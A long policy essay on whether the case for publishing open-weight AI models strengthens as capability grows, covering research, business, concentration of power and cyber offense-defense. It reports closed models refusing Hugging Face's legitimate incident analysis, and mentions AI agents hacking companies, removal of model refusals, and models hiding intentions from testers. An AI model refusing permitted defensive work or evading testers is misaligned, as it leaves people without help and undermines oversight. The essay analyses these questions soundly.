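For the benefit to keep growing, people must be able to do something with the weights that becomes more valuable with each stronger model, such as looking inside it for the cause of a behaviour that weaker models don't show. The benefit can also grow because closed models become more restricted. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an attack like launching one, so the company turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. If closed developers put the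 tightest limits on their strongest models, open weights will be worth more among the most capable models. But those limits exist because an attacker might make the same request, so this part of the benefit grows together with the harm.

The three possibilities predict different behaviour:

| Benefit of openness | What researchers would do | What businesses would do |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Keep using the same small models when stronger ones come out | Rarely replace the models they host or modify |
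| Levelling off | Move up to a certain size and stay there | Upgrade until a model is adequate, then choose by price |
| Growing | Move to the largest open models and get results that smaller ones cannot give | Pay more to host or modify each stronger model |

Researchers' choice of models is imperfect evidence of whether research benefits grow with capability, because a researcher who stays with a small model may have no need for a large one or no money to run it.

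### Research that needs the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open models. They sorted the papers by what the researchers had done with a model and found that 258 described work that required the model's weights.

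| Use of the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or field | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Studying the model's internals | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Further general training on large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |

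The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers did several of these things. Miller and colleagues also read 137 papers that used closed models, and in nearly all of them the researchers had only sent the models questions and recorded the answers. Some companies offer fine-tuning through an interface, but they reveal little about how it works, which limits what a scientist can conclude from the result.

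For a good deal of research, a model available only through an interface is of little or no use, so openness provides nearly all the value. That makes the benefit of openness large, but it doesn't mean the benefit grows with capability. In 2021 Stanford researchers introduced prefix-tuning, a lightweight way of adapting a model without changing most of its parameters, and demonstrated it on GPT-2. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 4,000 times. A weak model was enough because the contribution was a method that people could later apply to stronger models.

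Forty-nine of the 258 papers used GPT-2, almost as many as used Llama 3, which shows that researchers can do influential work with a very weak model. The counts don't measure popularity, since the study took at most 100 highly cited papers for each model family.

In other research, the quality of the starting model clearly matters. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Miller and colleagues think this work depended on the general knowledge the models already had, and that researchers may learn more from fine-tuning better ones. The benefit to this kind of research should therefore grow as open models improve, at least up to a point.

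### The sizes of model that researchers use

One person who replied to Greenblatt's post claimed that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, then among the largest open models, and were instead using models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. R1 has 671 billion. The commenter concluded that publishing the best small model and publishing a frontier model are separate decisions, and that publishing the small model brings most of the research benefit. Greenblatt answered that people did use the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and predicted that they would increasingly use somewhat bigger models.

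Research on models' internals still relies heavily on small models. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on a single graphics card. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, researchers mainly use models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters to check such methods before scaling them up. Above 10 billion parameters, the main open collections of these tools cover only Google's Gemma models. Researchers have also applied the technique to GPT-4, but outsiders cannot download the model to extend that work.

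Downloads follow a similar pattern. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about 75% of downloads. By May 2026, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model had 206.8 million downloads, compared with 24.8 million for DeepSeek-R1. This ratio probably exaggerates the difference in use, because automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

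The same data give some support to Greenblatt's prediction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, compared with 21.6 million for the most popular 70-billion-parameter Llama. Safety researchers have also made some use of the very largest models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite two 2025 studies as examples of how the release of R1 made independent work on a near-frontier model possible.

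A count of safety papers by model size would be much better evidence than any of this. Miller and colleagues reviewed papers only through 2024, before R1 came out, and most people who download a model are not safety researchers. Still, the reply seems roughly right about where most of the work happens. The downloads suggest only a modest shift, as Greenblatt predicted.

Researchers' budgets probably explain part of the pattern. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 is expensive, and retraining it or recording its internal activity takes even more memory. On a widely used general index, Mozilla puts the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics chip 23 points below. Cheaper hardware might lead many researchers to use larger models, in which case the models they use now would understate how much they could gain from larger ones.

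Lambert nevertheless expects open models to drive the next ten years of AI research while staying six to nine months behind closed ones. He considers that lag acceptable because the role of open models is to let people explore ideas that companies would not pursue. One of his examples is a family of designs that combine the attention mechanism of current models with an alternative that needs less computation. The early versions wrote poorly, but researchers adjusted the design and tested it at smaller scales over about two and a half years, and then several leading developers of open models adopted it. Lambert has an interest in this view, since his institute makes open models that trail the frontier, but the example is fair. Exploratory work of this kind seems to depend more on having many adequate models than on having the strongest one.

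### What businesses save and what they choose

The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated that customers could cut their spending on AI by more than 70%, or about $25 billion a year worldwide, by switching from closed models to suitable open ones. They found that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones on release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. Their data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Closed models still had about 80% of the usage and 96% of the revenue, ITPro reported.

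The $25 billion is money that customers could have saved but didn't, and it comes from comparing open models with different, closed ones, so it does not measure the benefit of openness. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) matched models more closely and still found open ones 90% cheaper at the same measured level of intelligence. But even a perfect match would not show how much of the price gap comes from publishing the weights, since developers of open models may also spend less or accept lower profits.

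Openness must account for some of the gap, because other companies can host an open model and compete on price. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first such rise for an open model. Rival hosts were free to undercut DeepSeek because the weights were public.

Customers moved towards open models quickly in 2026. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on the company's gateway, which connects business applications to AI models, rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. Their share reached 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). In July, however, they accounted for only 8.6% of spending, while Anthropic's closed models accounted for 65% of spending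 and 30% of tokens.

According to Vercel, customers first decide what level of model a task requires and then choose within that level by price. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the money. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a pricing model with a similar result, in which users with low-value tasks take the cheap open model and users with high-value tasks stay with the premium one. This is consistent with the July letter's advice to keep frontier-scale models for frontier problems, and suggests that the benefit levels off for most routine work as models grow more capable.

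However, the level that counts as adequate keeps rising. In the later journal version of their article, Demirer and colleagues report that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. According to a passage reproduced in the newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms used part of the savings to buy better models. The median intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Vercel's data show a similar pattern. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 won substantial business at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, and K3 took little of its traffic from older Kimi models. Demirer and colleagues also found that the demand for intelligence varies widely between applications. If each application has its own ceiling, the total benefit can keep rising long after the simplest uses stop gaining.

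Much of this evidence is about cheap models and only indirectly about open weights. Vercel's open-weight figures cover four developers that all sell their own models through an interface, so customers could have bought the same models if the weights had stayed private. Businesses that modify a model provide better evidence, because a closed interface allows only limited changes. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on versions customised for particular customers. Fireworks said this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer.

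By comparison, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 30 trillion a day. One host's customised models therefore seem to carry more traffic than all of OpenRouter, the service on which Nagle and Yue based their estimate. Estimates based on OpenRouter may miss the customers who gain most from having the weights. But the Fireworks figure comes from the company's own announcement, and Lambert calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". The figure also doesn't show whether those customers chose large or small models.

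Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers suggests that stronger open models alone would not help businesses much. Asked about obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Only 17% said that performance was not good enough, which tied for the least common of the ten complaints. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it might prefer to blame tools and hosting. But its finding is consistent with customers passing up open models that cost a tenth as much, presumably for reasons other than test scores.

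### The case for a growing benefit

A supporter of openness can object that averages are a poor guide to the most valuable uses. Most tokens may go to routine summaries, but a single scientific discovery could be worth more than all those summaries. If only the strongest models can make such discoveries, and laboratories can improve those models further by training them on their own unpublished data, a frontier model's weights would be worth far more to science than an older model's.

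Stock returns offer some support for the idea that value is concentrated in the most capable models. *AI Premium*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, links companies' stock returns to how closely their shares move with different kinds of AI use. Shares that move with the use of closed models, paying users and long prompts earned a large premium, while those that move with casual or open-weight use did not. The result probably understates the value of open models, because their main effect is to lower prices. The gains from lower prices go to customers and may never appear as a premium on any company's shares.

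Discoveries may need the strongest models, as the objection says, but most don't obviously need the models' weights. A scientist can use an interface to ask a frontier model for a molecule or a proof. The weights matter when the scientist has to modify the model, and the Ohio State result can support either side in that case. A stronger starting model might have done even better, but the team's modified open models beat two of the strongest closed models of the time on many tasks, so specialised training made up for a gap in general capability.

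The objection is harder to answer for research on AI safety. Some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in strong models, because weak ones lack the skill to carry them out. A model can't hide its intentions from its testers, for example, unless it can work out what they are looking for. Researchers who studied only small models could then spend years studying the wrong models, and even conclude that the problem didn't exist.

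Some effects show up less clearly in small models. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of decisions under uncertainty, planned to use five open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on one workstation. It added two frontier models after early tests showed that the predicted effect was cleaner in capable models. It was also testing a claim about strong reasoning models, which results from weak ones could not have settled. But the study needed only the models' answers, so access through an interface was enough. The benefit of openness would grow with capability for a project that had to trace such an effect inside the network, because that project would need the weights.

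Casper and colleagues also write that the work most relevant to risk will examine how realistic changes to training data affect frontier models. Publishing the weights is of limited help here, because researchers can test changes to the original training data only by repeating the training.

Supporters can also point out that a limit on open releases would do more damage the longer it lasted. Open models now reach capabilities similar to those of frontier models some months later, so outside researchers can expect to study most new behaviour after that delay. If governments froze open releases at the level of late 2026, the delay would lengthen every year, and a model that is adequate for safety research today could be a poor guide to the systems of 2029. For this kind of research, adequacy depends on how far the open model is behind the frontier, so the benefit levels off only as long as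 open models keep improving.

Closed developers could meet much of this need themselves. Greenblatt thinks that better access for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefit of open weights, since they mainly want to fine-tune models, use versions without refusals and examine internals. Miller and colleagues agree that companies could in principle offer far more through their interfaces, but note that wider access could expose trade secrets and weaken a company's competitive position. As long as companies keep access narrow, an outside group that needs to look inside a very strong model has to use the best open one it can afford to run.

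## The argument from concentration of power

Supporters of open weights argue that the more AI can do, the more dangerous it becomes for a few companies or governments to control it. They say this argument therefore keeps growing stronger, unlike those from privacy and routine business use.

The argument rests on four premises: capable AI gives power to whoever controls it, closed models put that power in few hands, open weights spread it, and power is safer when many people share it. The first two are fairly secure. A model that can do the work of a thousand skilled people gives its owner more power than a model that drafts emails, and few companies can afford to train a leading model. Most of the dispute is about whether publishing weights spreads power and whether spreading it makes people safer.

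Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. Seger was the lead author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some very capable models should not be opened at first. The two positions are compatible, because the arguments against opening a particular model can outweigh even the clearest argument for it.

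### How supporters make the case

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the best-known version of this argument on 10 August 2026 in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. A Meta model had hacked another company days earlier, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose. If everyone had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better advice. He makes the same argument about hacking and business. He also rejects the hope that a single benevolent superintelligence could serve everyone, because people's values conflict. In his view, the "most dangerous scenario" is that leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for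 themselves, since no other system could then hold theirs in check.

Most of the essay is about wide access, of which open weights are only one part. Meta, which moved from open releases to closed ones and partly back, plans to offer billions of people free or cheap personal AI agents and to publish some models. But someone whose superintelligent lawyer is a Meta service would lose that lawyer if Meta stopped providing it. The example supports open weights only if access through a company is too easy to withdraw or distort.

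In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, warns of "digital feudalism". Workers, small businesses and public agencies would automate their work with tools they must rent from a handful of firms and cannot inspect or adapt. This is lock-in across a whole society. A single locked-in customer loses money when the supplier changes its terms, but a supplier that everyone depends on can influence what everyone is able to do.

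Events around Claude Mythos gave some support to this worry. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies, so that they could repair weaknesses in their own systems. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, came out in June and passed requests on risky subjects to an older model. It told users about the switch unless a request looked like distillation. AI researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible in those cases too. The incident was small, but users of a closed model have little chance of detecting such a change unless the company discloses it.

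The Stimson Center also notes that the US government's order to suspend foreign access followed a public clash over military use of Claude, and worries that governments could use safety measures to punish companies that displease them. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for a first-of-its-kind model. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, also accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. These writers don't deny the dangers of misuse, but they think policymakers have neglected the danger of concentrating power.

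### Bostrom's analysis of 2017

Elon Musk made this argument in 2015, when he defended the founding of OpenAI on the grounds that if everyone had AI powers, no small group could have a superpower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this reasoning in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" to mean publishing source code and scientific findings. Publishing weights goes further in one respect, because people can use them without repeating the training, but much of his analysis still applies.

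Bostrom separates the control problem of building AI that does what its designers intend from the political problem of ensuring that whoever gains power from AI uses it for the common good. On the political problem, he agrees with Musk that openness makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits. But if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence goes to those who already have money or political power. Some people might prefer that outcome to being ruled by whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough.

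He also describes an effect in the other direction, using a deliberately simple model in which building an advanced AI requires several key ideas. Suppose a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding any one idea in the time available, which gives a team of 100 about a 63% chance. If the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 250,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the team is only about 63 times as likely to find it. Openness therefore makes it easier for a small and possibly unrepresentative group to build the AI first. This matters less while training a leading model is so expensive, because the lone researcher could not afford to use the idea.

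On the control problem, Bostrom's main concern is that openness makes the race between developers closer. If making a finished system safe takes six more months, a developer with a long lead can take that time, but one with close rivals may lose its lead by doing so. But openness can also let outsiders examine a project, and they may notice risks that its own staff have persuaded themselves to dismiss.

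Bostrom tentatively concludes that openness makes the political problem worse overall if the aim is to reduce existential risk. He says the answer may differ for someone who cares mainly about people alive now. For that person, getting some share of an immensely rich future matters far more than getting a large share, and a closer race makes it more likely that many people get a share.

He observes that a developer that keeps the option to stop publishing weights cannot credibly present its openness as a promise to share power, because it would stop exactly when the promise started to matter. This is awkward for supporters who would publish weights only until models become dangerous.

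### Everyone has the weights and one actor has the chips

Suppose everyone has the weights of the world's most capable model, but one company or government owns nine-tenths of the chips that can run it.

The others can still get legal advice, check their own software for security holes or plan a protest, and the large owner cannot refuse them, read their questions or alter the answers. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation writes that activists have used AI agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. Such work needs only a little computing power, but Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need.

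The large owner can run nine copies of the model for every one the others run. This advantage is decisive wherever the quantity of work matters, such as searching the world's software for weaknesses or running thousands of experiments at once. The owner can also train a better model and keep it private, so everyone may have the same weights only until the next training run finishes.

A standard formula for contests can be used to estimate roughly how much the weights help the others. In it, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources raised to a power, *a*, which is higher when extra resources count for more. The table shows the chance of beating the large owner, first if the others pool their chips and then if one of a thousand equal holders acts alone.

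| How much extra chips count | Others pool their chips | One of a thousand acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Little (*a* = 0.5) | 25% | 1% |
| In proportion (*a* = 1) | 10% | 0.01% |
| A great deal (*a* = 2) | 1.2% | Almost zero |

If the large owner kept the weights to itself and sold no access, every figure would be zero. Publishing the weights therefore spreads some power, but only a little when extra chips give a large advantage or when the others can't work together.

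In Zuckerberg's courtroom, too, everyone may have the same superintelligent lawyer, but a large company can pay for its copy to think about the case a thousand times longer. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that using ten times more computing power to run a model can improve it as much as using three to ten times more to train it, though the gains often flatten after a few more tenfold increases. The poorer side can nearly catch up if the gains flatten early, but otherwise the richer side has the better lawyer. Ord concludes that open weights become somewhat less important, for both good and ill, where performance depends heavily on the computing power used to run the model.

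Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, though less than in the thought experiment. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. The five companies compete with one another and rent out much of what they own. The leading AI developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI expects they may use a much larger share within a few years.

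Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, reports that companies hosting open models struggle to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so many. He expects closed laboratories to win through their greater scale while the shortage lasts. Spreading models across many companies can also strengthen whoever sells the chips. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips.

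Zuckerberg himself thinks computing power decides the balance of power. He expects the authorities to stay ahead of criminals because they can run the same models on more chips. He also considers an AI that improves itself until it gets 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Such an AI could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's chips. He proposes that Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity and commit most of it to the goals of individual people. That commitment would come from the companies whose power is in question, and having a copy of the weights would not help anyone enforce it.

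### When a small group can cause mass harm

Zuckerberg's examples are contests, in which one lawyer or business can check another, but some harms don't require anyone to win a contest. Bostrom imagines that biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection remains prohibitively expensive. In a world with many independent actors, he expects someone would eventually release it, through blackmail, war, accident or a wish to end the world. Everyone's safety then depends on the restraint of each person who has the means, so spreading the means increases the number of people who could each endanger everyone.

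The risk rises quickly with the number of people who could cause the disaster. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of causing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, the chance is 0.001% for ten people, about 10% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. The formula ignores that people may learn to defend themselves, and whether AI helps more with defence than with attack is a separate question. But ordinary checks and balances help little here, because a rival with an equally good model can't recall a pathogen that someone has already released.

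Supporters reply that any one person is very unlikely to do serious harm. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change course if harmful examples began to appear. Changing course would work for a model on Meta's servers, but it would come too late for one whose weights are already public. Brooks argued in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim was about the models of the time, and people who argue that rising capability strengthens the case for open weights cannot assume that the danger will stay the same.

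Concentrated ownership of chips does little to stop small groups from misusing open-weight models. As Ord points out, someone who wants high performance on a few tasks, such as getting information needed for a biological weapon, doesn't have to run a model at scale. This is a serious problem for the argument from concentration of power, because the weights alone could give a small group what it needs for one attack while leaving it far too weak to compete with a company that owns most of the chips.

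Zuckerberg also expects many competing AI agents to keep any dangerous AI in check. Bostrom considered this idea and found it doubtful. He observed that competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Systems built from the same template may also share the same flaw, and a million copies of one downloaded model would be an extreme case.

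### The dangers of closed control

Supporters of open weights can fairly object that a comparison is lopsided if it counts mass harm only from open models. A company or government with far better AI than anyone else might use it to seize power and keep it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work. This danger also grows with capability, and its results could be permanent.

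How much open weights would reduce the risk of concentrated power depends on who is trying to take power. They help most against a company that exploits its customers' dependence, because the customers can switch to an open model. They help less against a laboratory that secretly keeps its best model for itself, because allowing laboratories to publish weights doesn't require them to. A rival's open model could still limit that laboratory's power if it were close enough behind, but the lag of several months that AISI measured for cyber skills might be too long once the leader's AI was improving itself.

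The protection is even weaker against a government. Gladstein's activists gain from open models, but the regimes they oppose can download the same files, usually have many more chips, and can confiscate chips from others. Open weights do stop a government from cutting off everyone's access with one order to one company, as the United States did in June 2026. That is valuable, but it isn't enough to prevent a seizure of power.

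Bostrom also distinguishes a small group capturing the future for its own purposes from the world gaining some way to make binding decisions together, such as forbidding a weapon that no country can defend against. Critics of concentration sometimes treat the two as one. Making such decisions together requires some central authority, but many people could have a say in it. Someone could therefore fear the capture of AI by a few companies and still want only a few accountable institutions to hold the most dangerous models.

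### Audits, competition law and public computing

The think tank Chatham House calls concentration of power a fundamental AI risk that can be reduced only by decentralising access to the technology and its use. Even if that is right, publishing weights is one of several ways to decentralise them.

Audits address the problem of secret models, which open weights mostly leave unsolved. Outside inspectors could check whether a developer is using a stronger model than it has disclosed, or has trained one to favour its owner. Bostrom recommended a similar partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. Brooks would accept a requirement for independent evaluation before release. Zuckerberg is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the company's safety criteria and review each release against them, but this may not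 cover models that Meta keeps for itself. Audits also depend on someone being willing to act on the findings, and auditors who answer to the government offer little protection against abuses by that government.

Competition law can address control of chips and cloud services, which publishing weights does not change. Regulators can block mergers, forbid exclusive supply deals or make a cloud company serve its rivals on equal terms. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority set out the risks to competition in AI models in April 2024. Cases are slow, and even a successful one would leave power with several large companies, which would hardly satisfy Brooks. But several strong competitors are a real obstacle to any one of them taking power, and preserving competition does not give dangerous capabilities to the general public.

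Public computing directly addresses the problem of the nine-tenths. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A government could also use public computers to give universities and small companies access to models whose weights stay private. But public computers belong to the state, so they shift power away from companies without necessarily giving it to citizens.

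None of these measures gives a dissident a private copy of a model, as an open release does. An open model somewhat behind the frontier is probably good enough for most of the uses that Gladstein describes.

### Whether the argument grows faster than the harms

The danger of concentrated power clearly grows as models become more capable. But the amount of that danger that open weights remove may not grow as fast, particularly if chips and self-improving AI come to matter more than having a given model.

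Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that someone uses AI to seize lasting power if the strongest models stay closed, and that publishing the weights would reduce that risk by a quarter, or half a percentage point. If the models don't give anyone the means to cause a comparable disaster, no added risk of mass harm offsets that reduction, and the argument for openness is strong.

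Suppose greater capability raises the chance of a seizure of power to 10%, and publication removes only a tenth of that risk because computing power matters more. The benefit of publication then doubles to one percentage point. But if the same advance gives 100,000 people the means to cause an equally bad disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so over the same period, publication adds about 9.5 percentage points of risk. The added risk would equal the benefit if each person's chance were about one in 10 million.

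Nobody knows how likely permanent tyranny or catastrophic misuse is. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be far worse than a disaster from which people could recover should accept more risk of misuse to prevent it. But the benefit of publishing weights grows at most as fast as the danger of a takeover, whereas the harm can jump from almost nothing to enormous once a model provides the last thing an attacker needs. Until then, concentration of power is probably the best reason to publish stronger models, and it becomes a better reason as they improve. After that, the harm seems likely to grow faster than the benefit, and the worry about power becomes a better reason to inspect closed laboratories and distribute chips more widely than to publish the most dangerous weights.

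## Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers

The harm a more capable open model does depends partly on how well people can use it to protect themselves. The industry letter argued that defenders need AI as strong as the attackers'. Closed developers refuse many security requests and reserve their best hacking models for approved customers, which leaves many defenders without AI that strong. Publishing a strong model's weights would give those defenders access to it, and supporters conclude that this would help defence more than attack.

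That conclusion needs more than equal access, because giving both sides the same tool can favour either of them.

### When both sides get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. The first half of the wall does little good because invaders can go round it, so the second half adds far more protection for the same cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect many conflicts to follow this pattern, in which extra investment on both sides favours attack at first and defence later.

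Their software example concerns flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Attackers and defenders both search for them, and a flaw is useful to the attackers only if the defenders have missed it. If a program has *N* flaws, and the attackers find *A* of them and the defenders *D*, then on average:

*flaws the attackers can use = A × (N − D) / N*

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides with equally good tools, the formula gives these results:

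| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When tools for finding software flaws are poor, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so better tools give attackers more to exploit. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, better tools leave attackers with fewer to exploit, because defenders find most of them too. A model that improves everyone's search would therefore make software less safe up to some level of capability and safer beyond it. If that is right, the argument that open models help defenders could be weak for today's models and strong for much better ones.

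The formula leaves out at least two things. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence wins in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear. The formula also treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated. The flaws found by different automated tools may overlap more than those found by different human experts, which would help defenders. The overlap would presumably be larger still if both sides ran the same downloaded model.

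### Publishing a model or choosing who gets it

A developer can also give a strong model only to selected defenders. The same formula allows a rough comparison. Suppose two companies each have a program with 100 flaws, and everyone can now find 10 of them. A new model would let anyone who has it find 70, and a stronger one 95. The table shows how many flaws attackers could use, on average, at each company.

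| Who has the new model | It finds 70 | It finds 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 9 |
| Both companies, but not the attackers | 3 | 0.5 |
| One of the two companies | 6 | 4.75 |
| Everyone | 21 | 4.75 |

Publishing the weaker of the two models more than doubles the danger, so selective access is better even though it leaves one company out. Publishing the stronger model roughly halves the danger, which is as good as selective access that reaches half the companies. If selective access reached fewer than half, publication would be better. The case for openness is therefore strongest when a model is very good at finding flaws and the developer has approved few users.

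### Finding a flaw and fixing it

All of these figures are based on the assumption that defenders repair every flaw they find. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Publication helps defenders only where they can act on what they learn. In software they often can, because a company can write a fix and send it to all its users, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same is true of AI research in general.

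If defenders fix only four-fifths of the flaws they find, publishing the stronger model leaves attackers with about 23 usable flaws instead of 4.75. Even if the model found every flaw, attackers would still have 20. Attackers can also learn from a fix where the flaw was, so an organisation that installs the fix late may be worse off than before.

Anthropic tried selective access with Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Vetted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). This result favours selective access, but the figure only counts vulnerabilities found, and defenders benefit only if they are fixed.

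### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face is the best-known case of a defender that closed models refused to help. The company confirmed this in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, within days of discovering the break-in. The attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then collected credentials and spread into several internal systems over a weekend.

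Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the attacker had done. This required submitting many real attack commands, which the closed models' guardrails blocked. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the company finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, on the company's systems.

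This is strong evidence for one step of the supporters' argument, that guardrails can stop a legitimate defender in an emergency and that the defender can use an open model instead. It is weaker evidence that open models help defence overall. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run a very large model, which most victims of an attack do not. GLM-5.2 also helped it understand an intrusion it had already detected, and nobody knows how much worse things would have gone if the analysis had taken days.

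Closed models carried out this attack, and an open model helped investigate it. But the attackers were OpenAI's test agents, whose refusals had been reduced, so the episode is weak evidence of what criminals could do with the versions OpenAI sells.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before they need it. Developers of closed models could remove much of the problem by approving security teams in advance, though the teams would still have to send their evidence to an outside company. Hugging Face also didn't need the best model available. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, four months before GLM-5.2.

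### What attackers gain from privacy

The privacy that protected Hugging Face's evidence is just as useful to criminals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers who misused closed models used to risk exposure. They could open fake accounts and trick a model into helping, but the provider logged everything, so defenders might later discover their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk kept many attackers from making full use of AI agents.

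He believes GLM-5.2 removed the risk. Someone can run it on eight Nvidia H200 chips in a warehouse, and he thinks retraining it to accept any request is trivial. He expects criminals to start renting such models to one another, as they already trade malware and stolen passwords.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on several hacking benchmarks, and AISI found it level with a Claude model from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Saxe repeats reports that GLM-5.2 matched or nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but those reports overstate its hacking ability. This doesn't undermine his argument, because an attacker who wants to avoid observation needs only a model that is good enough for the job.

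It is harder to say how much being observed had deterred attackers. Saxe infers a deterrent effect from how little attackers had used AI agents, but their low use could have other causes. He also mentions Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used Claude despite the logging. The logging did not deter them, but it let Anthropic see what they were doing and warn others.

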